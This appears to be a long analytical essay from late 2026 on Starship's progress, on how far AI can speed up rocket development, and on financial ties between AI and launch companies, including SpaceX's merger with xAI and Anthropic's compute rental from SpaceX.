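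The November catch showed that a Starship upper stage can return, which is an important step. SpaceX officials said it demonstrated that Starship is fully reusable, but the company has not yet recovered both stages from one flight or flown an upper stage twice. The table compares the design goals with the results up to early December 2026.

| | Design goal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 100 tonnes, or up to 60 Starlink V3 satellites | 26 V3 satellites on each of two orbital flights |
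| Recovery | Both stages on every flight | One upper stage and three boosters, never both stages from the same flight |
| Reuse of the upper stage | Rapid, as with an airliner | None |
| Launch rate | Several launches a day | Four flights in 2026 |
| Cost | At least 99% below the historical average, so at most $185 per kilogram | Not published |

If Starship's heat shield needs weeks of repair after each flight, SpaceX could recover every vehicle and still launch slowly. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told investors in the summer that he considered the problem effectively solved, according to Payload. The shield appeared to work well in November, but the best evidence would be a second flight of the same vehicle. Flight 16 won't provide that evidence because SpaceX is using two new stages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*.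 SpaceX had hoped to launch Flight 16 from Florida, but the first launch there may have to wait until February.

SpaceX's test flights are getting closer together. The gap fell from 66 days between Flights 13 and 14 to 46 days between Flights 14 and 15. SpaceX aims to launch Flight 16, with another 26 satellites, on 16 December at the earliest (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). A launch that day would shorten the gap to 33 days.

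Starship could change the launch market while flying far less often than several times a day. SpaceX carried about 2,200 tonnes to orbit in 2025, and 22 Starship flights with full loads of 100 tonnes could carry as much. One launch every two weeks or so would therefore double SpaceX's capacity if it kept flying Falcon 9 at the same rate. That seems possible within a year or two, provided Starship can carry its full load. The cost goal of $185 per kilogram, 93% below the $2,700 that SpaceX quotes for Falcon 9, is more doubtful. PitchBook's analysts, who write for investors, forecast a drop of about 80% in SpaceX's own launch costs once full reuse works at scale. Even that drop would give SpaceX far lower costs than a rival with a Falcon 9-style rocket.

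But SpaceX is relying on Starship before proving that it can reuse the rocket. It launched 78 times in the first half of 2026, down from 84 a year earlier, and in the second quarter it spent about $1.1 billion on research and development in its space business, mostly for Starship. If Starship took several more years to become dependable, Chinese companies and Blue Origin would be catching up with a Falcon 9 fleet that had stopped growing.

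### Less room for customers

SpaceX's own demand for launches leaves fewer Falcon 9 flights for other customers. Eight people told Reuters that at least seven spacecraft companies had recently been unable to book flights because Falcon 9 was full until 2028 or 2029. These sources attributed the shortage to SpaceX's planned move to Starship.

Akhil Rao, a former NASA economist, told Reuters that when SpaceX sells a launch, it gives up the profit it could have made by launching its own satellites. The lowest price it should accept is therefore the cost of the launch plus that lost profit. Analysts estimate that a Starship full of Starlink satellites could bring in tens of millions of dollars more than one carrying a customer's payload. Cheaper rockets will not necessarily lower prices for customers as long as SpaceX has more profitable payloads of its own to launch. Orbital data centres, if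 they work, would also compete for room on its rockets.

SpaceX is still launching for customers with existing contracts, and the launch shortage falls mainly on new customers. Its schedule for December 2026 included satellites for two of Starlink's competitors, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, as well as several missions for American intelligence agencies and the Space Force. The US government has especially good access to launches. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five of NASA's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station.

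SpaceX's prospectus warns that the company may put its own payloads ahead of further government contracts and outside customers. Starship may not add much launch capacity for outside customers at first, because NASA is paying for it to land astronauts on the Moon, which will take dozens of refuelling flights and tests, and SpaceX wants to use the rocket to launch its own satellites.

Money alone would not get an AI company into space quickly. If the company needed a few launches, it could wait its turn or pay another customer for an earlier booking. If it needed hundreds, it would be asking SpaceX to hold back its own most profitable business, possibly to help a competitor. Or it could order from companies whose rockets are grounded or still in development, as Amazon has done, and wait years for the first launch.

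### What a challenger would have to copy

SpaceX streamed its landings live, so any engineer could see from the first one that the idea worked, and the basic method was no secret. The slow work was building engines that restart and throttle reliably, testing vehicles until they stopped crashing, setting up factories and finding enough payloads. An AI lead might produce better designs, which would help with some of this work, but a company would still need the flights and the factories.

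Copying probably doesn't have to take ten years. Many of SpaceX's competitors started late because they doubted that reuse would pay with so few launches to sell. LandSpace went from a lost booster to a successful landing in eight months. The best evidence that copying is slow is Blue Origin, which had a very rich owner who wanted reusable rockets from the start and still landed its first orbital booster ten years after SpaceX. If a determined and well-funded company needs even five years, an AI lead of one year will end long before the new rocket flies regularly.

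SpaceX also keeps improving its rockets. A challenger that set out in 2016 to copy Falcon 9 would have finished just as SpaceX was beginning to recover Starship's upper stage. To overtake SpaceX, an AI company would have to aim for a fully reusable rocket from the start, without an existing launch business like Falcon 9 to pay for the tests.

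## What AI can and cannot speed up in building rockets

To build a reusable rocket, a company has to decide what the vehicle should do, design it, make and test the engines, set up a factory and a launch pad, and get a licence. Then it has to fly the rocket, find out what went wrong and fly again until it works. AI already greatly shortens some of this work. Whether the rocket flies much sooner depends on how much of the schedule is spent on thinking rather than on manufacturing, construction and test flights.

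### Requirements, simulation and design

Engineers start by writing requirements, such as how much the rocket must lift and how often each engine must restart. They must check that the requirements do not contradict one another and that a test covers each one. Most of this is reading and writing, which suits language models. At Blue Origin, AI agents (models that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one) check requirements, write test plans and draft documents for safety-critical software. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says they have cut the documentation burden by 40–60% and software development times by 40%. It also says agents sped up Blue Origin's lunar hardware development by 75%, but does not explain how that was measured. According to Istari Digital's *Blue Origin unveils space part made entirely by AI*, AI working within preset rules and limits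 produced one piece of lunar hardware, a device for turning moon dust into energy.

AWS and Istari both sell these tools, so their figures and descriptions probably show the results at their best. But independent research also finds gains in this kind of work. For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 30 people at manufacturers, AI developers and design software companies. They found that near-term gains are mostly in structured, repetitive work and in pulling together large amounts of data.

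Before building a rocket engine, engineers simulate how the gas in it will burn and how much heat and force its parts will have to withstand. A detailed simulation can take days on a large computer. A neural network trained on the results of many such simulations can predict the result for a new design almost instantly, but its predictions get less reliable the more the design differs from those in its training data.

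A research institute in Beijing and Peking University have built a platform of AI agents for rocket engines that covers design, simulation, manufacture and testing. The institute told People's Daily (*活力中国调研行｜AI，不仅让火箭造得更快了……*, 2026) that AI had made its calculations about a thousand times as efficient and had shortened the path from an idea to a physical test to two weeks. The traditional process takes months or years. Even cutting a full year to two weeks would be only a 26-fold speedup, far less than the reported gain in calculation. Most of the two weeks presumably goes on making the engine and preparing to fire it.

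The best-documented case outside China is LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai. Its specialised software, Noyron, unlike a general model such as Claude or GPT, uses physics and engineering rules to turn performance requirements directly into designs for parts that a factory can make. LEAP 71 went from specifications to firing two methane engines in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. One engine had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, in which the gas flows around a central spike so that the engine stays efficient from sea level to space.

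Each engine produced 20 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, enough to lift about two tonnes. Each of the nine engines on a Falcon 9 booster produces roughly 850 kN. Davies reported in the manufacturing magazine TCT that LEAP 71 planned to fire an engine of about 200 kN in 2026 and was checking whether it could manufacture a 2,000 kN design. Larger engines are harder to cool and to keep burning steadily, so the small ones don't show that the method would work at the size a large rocket needs.

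AI can also write much of a rocket's flight software. According to AWS, Blue Origin's AI agents can break down requirements and produce both code and tests for it. But an error in flight software can destroy a rocket, so engineers have to run the code on the real flight computers and prove that it meets safety standards. If these checks take as long as before, writing the code faster saves less time overall.

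NASA has already trusted a general-purpose AI model to plan a route for a vehicle that nobody can repair. Engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude to plan about 400 metres of driving for the Perseverance rover on Mars, and the rover completed the route on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the model studied the images human planners use and marked the points where the rover should take up its next instructions. Unlike a rover, a rocket cannot stop and wait during launch if something looks wrong.

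### Parts, engine tests and factories

AI can also help the suppliers that make parts. A plant in Long Beach, California, uses AI agents to help make circuit boards for spacecraft and weapons in weeks instead of the years they used to take, according to Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026). Much of the time saved must come from design and paperwork, since manufacturing a circuit board doesn't take years.

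In spring 2026, a student competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave 31 undergraduates, in seven teams, four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with essentially unlimited use of leading AI models. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that students used the models to learn design software, compare options and find suppliers. When the teams moved on to detailed drawings, the models' invented facts and poor physical understanding slowed them down. Later, the suppliers that students had found through AI showed no interest in their tight schedule, and those who delivered were mostly people the teams already knew.

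Two teams got as far as testing a complete engine. One had used AI heavily and had no experience with gas turbines. Its test combustor lit on the first attempt, but late deliveries delayed the team for weeks, and the engine's rotor then seized against its housing. The winning team had mostly avoided AI and knew more about engines. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can greatly accelerate hardware engineering but that manufacturing was still "the fundamental rate-limiting step".

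Two engines are too few to show whether AI helped or hurt, and the teams differed in experience as much as in their use of AI. Newer models would probably make fewer of the design errors, but they would help less with the late deliveries, which delayed even a project that needed only one small engine.

Printing parts in metal avoids only some of the waiting. Fraunhofer ILT, a German laser institute, reports that for an earlier 5 kN engine from LEAP 71, one company printed the copper-alloy body, the institute heat-treated it and the University of Sheffield helped prepare it for testing. Engineers then have to fire the engine. A booster engine must also run for its full burn time, restart and survive many flights, and the only way to find out whether a part lasts for 30 flights' worth of burning is to run the engine for about that long.

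After one engine works, the company has to make hundreds of the same quality. AI helps most with inspection at this stage. GE Aerospace, which makes aircraft engines, uses an assistant trained on 30 years of data to check new parts. Another of its tools halves the time it takes to review pictures of turbine blades. Setting up the production line is slower, because the company has to order machines, install them and adjust them until the parts come out right. SpaceX tells its engineers to simplify a process and speed it up before they automate it. That rule makes sense for a product that keeps changing, but it means the company adds robots late, after people have worked out each process.

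### Pads, licences and test flights

A launch pad needs deep foundations, a steel tower and tanks for very cold propellant. AI can improve the drawings and the order of work, but builders still have to wait for concrete to set and for suppliers to deliver large valves and tanks. Electricity supply can also be a constraint. According to the brokerage Upstox, SpaceX acknowledges that it has not yet secured enough launch sites and power for the launch rate it wants.

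AI can draft a launch license application and calculate where debris might fall, but officials set the pace of approval. They can also delay the next launch after a failure. When Starship's 12th flight, in May 2026, did not go as planned, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required SpaceX to investigate before launching it again (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026).

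The flight was the first for SpaceX's new Raptor 3 engines. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and more failed to run properly during the booster's attempted return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Six months later, on Flight 15, SpaceX lost the booster in an explosion shortly after liftoff, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026). SpaceX fires its engines on the ground before they fly, but a test stand cannot fully reproduce what happens to propellant in a booster that has just turned around at high speed.

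An AI model can search the data from a failed flight within hours. It may find a fault that people would miss, or connect the fault with a small irregularity in a test a year earlier. Sometimes the data fits several explanations, and engineers need another test to choose between them. The company still has to make the new part, test it and fit it to the next vehicle. Blue Origin uses more than 2,000 AI agents, yet New Glenn stayed grounded for months after its explosion in May.

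### What a partial speed-up is worth

The effect on the whole programme follows from a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the schedule that AI affects, and let s be how many times as fast that share becomes:

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

If AI makes a share p of the schedule s times as fast, the programme takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. If AI affects 40% of the schedule and makes it ten times as fast, the new time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old one. A ten-year programme then takes 6.4 years, which is 1.56 times as fast. Even if AI did its 40% instantly, the programme would still take six years, a speed-up of only 1.67 times.

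| Share of schedule affected (p) | Twice as fast there (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

No rocket company publishes its value of p, so 40% is a guess. It seems plausible for a programme that spends more time building and testing than designing. The right figure could be lower than engineers' timesheets suggest, because p is a share of calendar time, not working hours. If a team designs the next engine while builders finish the pad, completing the design early does not bring the launch forward.

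SpaceX took 63 days to get from Starship's Flight 12 to Flight 13. If a third of that time went on studying data and deciding what to change, and AI had done this work ten times as fast, the gap would have shrunk to about 44 days. That is a useful saving, but SpaceX had already reduced the gap between flights to 46 days by Flight 15.

### Rocket landing as a test case

Landing a booster looks like a problem that better thinking should solve, and part of it is. The guidance computer has to choose the engine's thrust T at each moment so that the rocket arrives at the landing point with no speed left, using as little propellant as possible. The motion obeys

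r̈ = g + T/m

where r is the rocket's position, r̈ its acceleration, g gravity and m its mass, which falls as the engine burns. The thrust must also stay within limits:

T_min ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ T_max

Planning a rocket landing is difficult because a large engine cannot throttle down smoothly to zero. Plotted by direction and strength, the thrusts it can produce form a hollow shell, so the point halfway between two of them may be a thrust the engine cannot produce. Mathematicians call such a set non-convex. A computer searching it may get stuck on a poor answer or take too long, and either can destroy a rocket that is seconds from the ground.

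Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, then at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a way round this in 2007, for landing on Mars. They added a new variable, Γ, and replaced the limits with

‖T‖ ≤ Γ and T_min ≤ Γ ≤ T_max

The hollow is gone because the thrust itself may now be smaller than T_min. The computer then minimises the total of Γ over the flight. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best solution always has ‖T‖ = Γ, so it obeys the original limits. A further change of variables deals with the falling mass and makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve it reliably and fast enough to use in flight.

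Any rocket company could read this mathematics from 2007 onwards. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015, Blue Origin in 2025 and LandSpace in 2026. Blue Origin already had working landing software in 2015, when it landed its small New Shepard rocket, which does not reach orbit, but it took ten more years to land an orbital booster. An AI model that found the mathematics in an afternoon would hardly have changed those dates, because the companies still needed engines that restart in a fast stream of air, a structure that survives re-entry and boosters they could afford to lose.

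Besides hardware, doubts about whether reuse would be profitable held many companies back. AI could have helped them with the software once they tried. LandSpace changed both software and hardware between its failed first attempt and its successful second, and it probably learned what to change from losing a booster.

### The case for a much larger speed-up

Treating p as fixed may be the weakest assumption in this calculation. Far more capable AI would not have to follow today's process. It might find a design that is cheaper to make and easier to test, or predict an engine's behaviour so well that engineers could skip whole test campaigns. Most of the steps that now look physical exist because people don't know enough, and a company that knew in advance what would fail would need few prototypes.

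Suppose a programme takes 100 weeks, with 40 weeks of design and analysis, 40 of testing and 20 of unavoidable construction. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes 64 weeks. If better simulation also removes half the testing, it takes 44 weeks, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the original. If it removes three quarters of the testing, the programme takes 34 weeks.

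AI could also speed up construction before robots can do the work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe workers with cameras and microphones who get advice from AI on each task, while other AI systems plan work across the site. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that total physical output could rise about tenfold with more people moving into manual work. They call their essay a rough research note, and the estimate rests mainly on today's gap between average and excellent workers and companies.

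If the sixfold gain from better workers and organisations applied in full to the physical 60% of a rocket programme, and AI made the other 40% ten times as fast, the whole programme would run about seven times as fast, taking 17 months instead of ten years. That is probably too optimistic for a company building its first rocket, because a firm can produce more without finishing its first project much sooner. A construction firm that becomes six times as productive might build six pads in the time it used to need for one, and still take nearly as long on each. Advice that brings an average firm up to the level of the best would also help SpaceX less than its rivals, because SpaceX is already one of the best-run manufacturers in its industry.

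Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than mental work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Simulations are also limited by data. They are only as good as the measurements behind them, and nobody can measure how a new alloy behaves in a new engine until someone builds one. Even so, AI could get more out of each test by choosing the most informative one and comparing the result with everything the company has recorded before, so developing a rocket may not always take as many test flights as it does now.

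The argument for a large speed-up would be much stronger if a company used AI to design a full-size booster engine and the first version passed its endurance tests, or if a new rocket reached orbit and landed within one or two attempts. Starship needed 14 flights to reach orbit, though SpaceX deliberately kept many of them short of orbit. The argument would also gain support if regulators accepted simulations in place of some physical tests. So far, AI has designed small engines that worked the first time they fired. This fits the optimistic view but doesn't show whether AI can speed up the expensive part of rocket development.

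The American company Cowboy Space unveiled its Big Iron rocket in October 2026. The rocket is 86 metres tall, and the company wants it to launch 20,000 orbital data centres (Wall, 2026, *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*). Cowboy Space aims for a first flight in late 2028, about two years after the unveiling, but new companies often miss such dates by years. If Big Iron does fly on time, it will be worth finding out how much of the time saved came from AI and how much from copying what SpaceX had already shown to work.

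### Who gains if AI companies sell to everyone

The companies with the best AI models currently sell them to almost anyone who pays, and rocket makers seem to choose whatever works. Blue Origin uses Amazon's own Nova models and Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. SpaceX owns the Grok models, but according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), some of its engineers were slow to adopt them because rival tools worked better, and some staff in its AI division used Claude for coding. That report dates from April, and Grok has improved since, but it suggests that SpaceX, the leader in launch, did not need to lead in AI to get good AI.

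When every rocket maker can buy the same AI model, the model alone gives none of them an advantage over the others. The benefit goes mainly to companies that already have pads, factories and frequent flights, because they can quickly turn a better design into hardware. A company that flies every two days can try out a model's suggestion within weeks, while a newcomer may have to wait years for its first flight.

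SpaceX also has more than 20 years of data from building and flying rockets, which AI companies cannot buy. In July 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would use its engineering data to train the next Grok model, except for material under US arms-export rules. According to ITHome's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), the exception will probably cover the most sensitive knowledge about engines and guidance, leaving data on manufacturing methods, materials and Starlink hardware for training. Hong's *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (2026) reports that Musk told employees in August that Grok would learn from the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work. SpaceX has not explained exactly what it will include.

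This could make Grok better at rocket engineering than models that are more capable in general. But if SpaceX sells the same model to the public, rivals could learn some of its manufacturing methods by asking the model. To avoid that, SpaceX would have to keep a separate version for its own engineers.

The AI leader could instead let only one rocket company use its best model. The formula suggests that this would achieve little while p is small. Suppose the favoured company's model makes 40% of the schedule 20 times as fast, and its rivals' models make the same 40% ten times as fast. The favoured company would then work 1.61 times as fast as before and its rivals 1.56 times, a difference of about 3%. If AI affected 90% of the schedule, the difference would be 31%. A better model might also take over tasks that weaker ones cannot do. If it raised the favoured company's p from 40% to 60%, at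 the same tenfold speed as its rivals, that company would be 39% faster than they are.

Withholding its best model from other rocket makers is therefore worthwhile for an AI leader only if AI can shorten the physical steps, and only for as long as rivals lack an equivalent model. Open-weight models are some months behind the best ones and a rocket takes years to build, so rivals could have an equivalent model before the rocket is finished. The AI leader would also lose sales to those other rocket makers and would need a partner that already has launch pads and factories.

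## Buying, renting and merging between AI and rocket companies

Instead of building its own launch pads and rocket factories, an AI company could buy launches, buy a rocket company or merge with one. These options look affordable, because the largest AI companies spend far more than the whole launch industry earns. But in the biggest deal between the two industries so far, Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so the money goes to the rocket company.

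### AI spending and the launch market

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of it is for data centres and their chips. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) puts the world launch market at $12–16 billion in 2025. At the planned rate, the four companies would spend as much in six to eight days as launch customers spent in that year. SpaceX's AI business had $16.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

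The launch figure is rough because most launch companies publish neither prices nor revenue. Space Foundation's higher figure of $19.2 billion is still less than ten days of the four companies' spending. At the list price of $74 million each, SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 would have cost about $12.2 billion, less than 2% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

But SpaceX used most of its 165 flights for Starlink, so it could sell only the rest. Part of the remaining market is also closed, because governments often insist on launching their satellites on domestic rockets. Within any one year, the number of flights depends on the boosters, pads and trained crews that already exist. Suppose AI companies brought an extra $10 billion to a launch market worth $14 billion, and no rocket maker could add a flight that year. The average price would rise by about 70%, and nothing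 more would reach orbit. Most of the extra money would go to companies that already had rockets, mainly SpaceX.

Over several years, higher prices would pay for new factories and pads, but they would not guarantee working rockets. The OECD counts more than 30 small-launcher projects announced over the past decade, of which only a few have reached orbit or entered commercial service.

### Buying launches

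Buying launches is the cheapest way for an AI company to put a few satellites in orbit. It is slow for a large fleet, because Falcon 9 is booked years ahead and SpaceX may put its own payloads first. An AI company could pay a supplier in advance to build a second pad or a larger factory, but it would share the risk that the rocket fails.

Even a huge order would not give the buyer a launch lead. The buyer pays the seller's price, which includes the seller's profit, so it cannot reach orbit more cheaply than the seller. If an AI company bought a hundred Falcon 9 flights, SpaceX would gain the experience of flying them, and the AI company would still own no rockets. Lacking a launch lead may not matter to a company that only wants its satellites in orbit.

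### Buying a rocket company

Buying SpaceX itself is not feasible. In October 2026, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* put its value at around $2 trillion, more than twice the planned 2026 capital spending of the four technology companies together. Even a buyer with that much money would need Elon Musk's consent, because he owns enough of SpaceX's ten-vote shares to decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Holders of those shares also elect a majority of the board.

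Blue Origin, ULA and China's CASC all have owners with reasons to keep them, and governments could also block some buyers. That leaves smaller companies, many of which have no large rocket in service. The buyer of such a company gets engineers, designs and perhaps a launch site, but still has to finish developing the rocket.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had approached Stoke Space, an American start-up developing a fully reusable rocket. One proposal was for OpenAI to invest billions of dollars in stages until it had a controlling stake. The talks were no longer active when the newspaper reported them.

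Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took a controlling stake in Relativity Space in March 2025 and became its chief executive. Relativity had launched only one rocket, in 2023, and it failed to reach orbit. Schmidt had left Google years earlier, so this was a rich investor buying a rocket company rather than an AI developer using its lead.

After buying a rocket start-up, a company could still face slow and expensive development, as Blue Origin did before it reached orbit. A buyer with better AI and SpaceX's example to copy might move faster. Doubling the spending would not necessarily halve the time, because each test depends on what engineers learned from the previous one. The start-up's engineers also hold much of the knowledge the buyer paid for, and they can leave after the takeover.

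A minority stake is easier to get but brings little control. In January 2015, Google and the investment firm Fidelity paid $1 billion for just under 10% of SpaceX. This was before SpaceX had landed a booster and long before the current generation of AI models. The stake has given Google a share in SpaceX's growth, but Musk still decides whose satellites fly first.

Jeff Bezos comes closest to matching Musk's combination of businesses. He owns Blue Origin and is a large shareholder in Amazon. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI start-up for engineering and manufacturing with $6.2 billion of funding. Its planned fields include aerospace. If its models prove unusually good at designing engines or running factories, Blue Origin would be an obvious place to use them. But Amazon has other shareholders, so Bezos cannot simply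 direct its money to his own rocket company.

### The merger of SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. xAI was founded in 2023 and in March 2025 bought the company that owns the social network X. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the deal did not face the usual obstacle of an unwilling seller. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026.

In 2025 the AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, which was more than the $4.4 billion operating profit of the business that includes Starlink. Its capital spending that year was $12.7 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for the Space segment, which contains the rockets. Adding the $3.0 billion that SpaceX spent on developing Starship brings the rocket total to $6.8 billion, about half the AI business's capital spending.

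SpaceX restated these 2025 figures as though it had already merged with xAI. The two were still separate companies that year, so the figures do not mean that SpaceX took money from its rockets to buy chips. The first quarter of 2026, most of which came after the merger, is a better guide to the combined company's choices. In that quarter, the company's capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on the Space segment.

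xAI had built its data centres remarkably quickly. It brought the first part of Colossus, its site in Memphis, Tennessee, into service in 122 days by using the shell of an existing factory. The first part of Colossus II took 91 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on a new site. The comparison flatters xAI a little, because it sets the first part of a project in an old building against a whole project on empty land. Still, the work took months, while developing a reusable rocket takes years.

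A rocket company can enter AI infrastructure through purchases much faster than an AI company can enter launch that way, in large part because of what is for sale. Nvidia sells the same AI chips to many customers, so a company with money, electricity and a building can have a large computing business within a year, whereas nobody sells finished reusable boosters to competitors.

Repeating the merger with a leading AI company would be much harder. Parekh put Anthropic's value at around $2 trillion too, so neither it nor SpaceX could easily buy the other for cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its own share sale, describes strong protections against a takeover. After the sale, a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, will generally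 choose a majority of the directors. SpaceX would have to persuade people who are legally required to weigh Anthropic's public mission against its shareholders' profits.

### What Anthropic, Google and Reflection rent

Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX rather than merge with it. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the original Colossus data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, Bloomberg reported.

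The maximum value of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX had grown to $84.5 billion by September, according to 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. It was $120.5 billion in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that each company had filed. SpaceX also has smaller tenants. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, rents some of Nvidia's latest chips at Colossus II, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Google has also signed a contract to rent computing from SpaceX.

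| Contract | Monthly payment at full capacity | Maximum total | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms in June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion, to May 2029 | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, terms in October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | About $6.3 billion, to the end of 2029 | After the first three months |

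Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026. From then on, it would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, nine times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's launch business. Four to five months of these payments would equal what the world spends on launches in a year.

Most of the $120.5 billion is not guaranteed, because either side can end the agreements by giving notice. If either side gave notice on both at the first opportunity, the later one would end around the end of May 2027. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would come to less than $19 billion.

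### Who depends on whom

SpaceX's third-quarter report lists a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer is Anthropic, though neither company has named it in its filings. If Anthropic had already been paying the full $3.1 billion a month, and nothing else had changed, it would have supplied about half of SpaceX's revenue.

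These payments have quickly changed SpaceX's finances. Its AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than nine times what it was a year earlier. That exceeded Starlink's revenue and helped SpaceX post its first operating profit as a public company, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. In principle, this money could strengthen SpaceX's launch lead. Five months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate would slightly exceed the roughly $15 billion that SpaceX had spent on Starship by mid-2026. For now, though, the AI business has no money left over for rockets, because its capital spending in the third quarter was more than twice its revenue.

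In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not depend heavily on Anthropic. It argued that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier AI computing was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. This argument was more convincing when Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month. At the October rate, SpaceX would need about 20 more customers the size of Reflection to replace Anthropic. Google or OpenAI could take a large share, but either could bargain harder knowing that SpaceX had expensive chips standing idle.

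Anthropic's weakness, by contrast, is that it needs computing immediately, and $3.1 billion a month adds up over a quarter to more than half of its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It does not name the supplier of the short-term computing, but the amount is very close to what Customer B paid SpaceX.

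Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing than for capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it plans to replace the short-term computing with that contracted capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, therefore expects SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. By early November its commitments to all suppliers had grown to $895.4 billion, so over the long term SpaceX is one supplier among many.

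But the replacements may come too late for a quick exit. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier getting financing or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of these commitments by September 2027, which suggests little of the capacity they cover will be running when Anthropic can first leave SpaceX. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He has an interest in that being true, since it would hold back SpaceX's competitors. If he is right, Anthropic may have to stay with SpaceX for longer than it would like.

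Musk has also said that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts of capacity from SpaceX, as Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Musk* in November. That would be about ten times the capacity of both Colossus sites as SpaceX described them in June. The claim comes from the seller and describes what Anthropic wants, not a signed contract, but the deal has grown steadily since May, so a further expansion is believable.

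Under the 90-day clause, Anthropic could leave SpaceX with idle data centres, and SpaceX could take back computing that Anthropic's customers rely on. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX may have wanted the option of using the chips for Grok later. Musk's public attacks on Anthropic's Claude, noted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), have not disrupted the deal so far.

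Over several years, SpaceX seems to depend more on Anthropic than Anthropic does on SpaceX, because Anthropic is arranging other suppliers and SpaceX has no other known customer of that size. Over the next few months, they probably need each other about equally.

### Does control of the hardware decide who leads?

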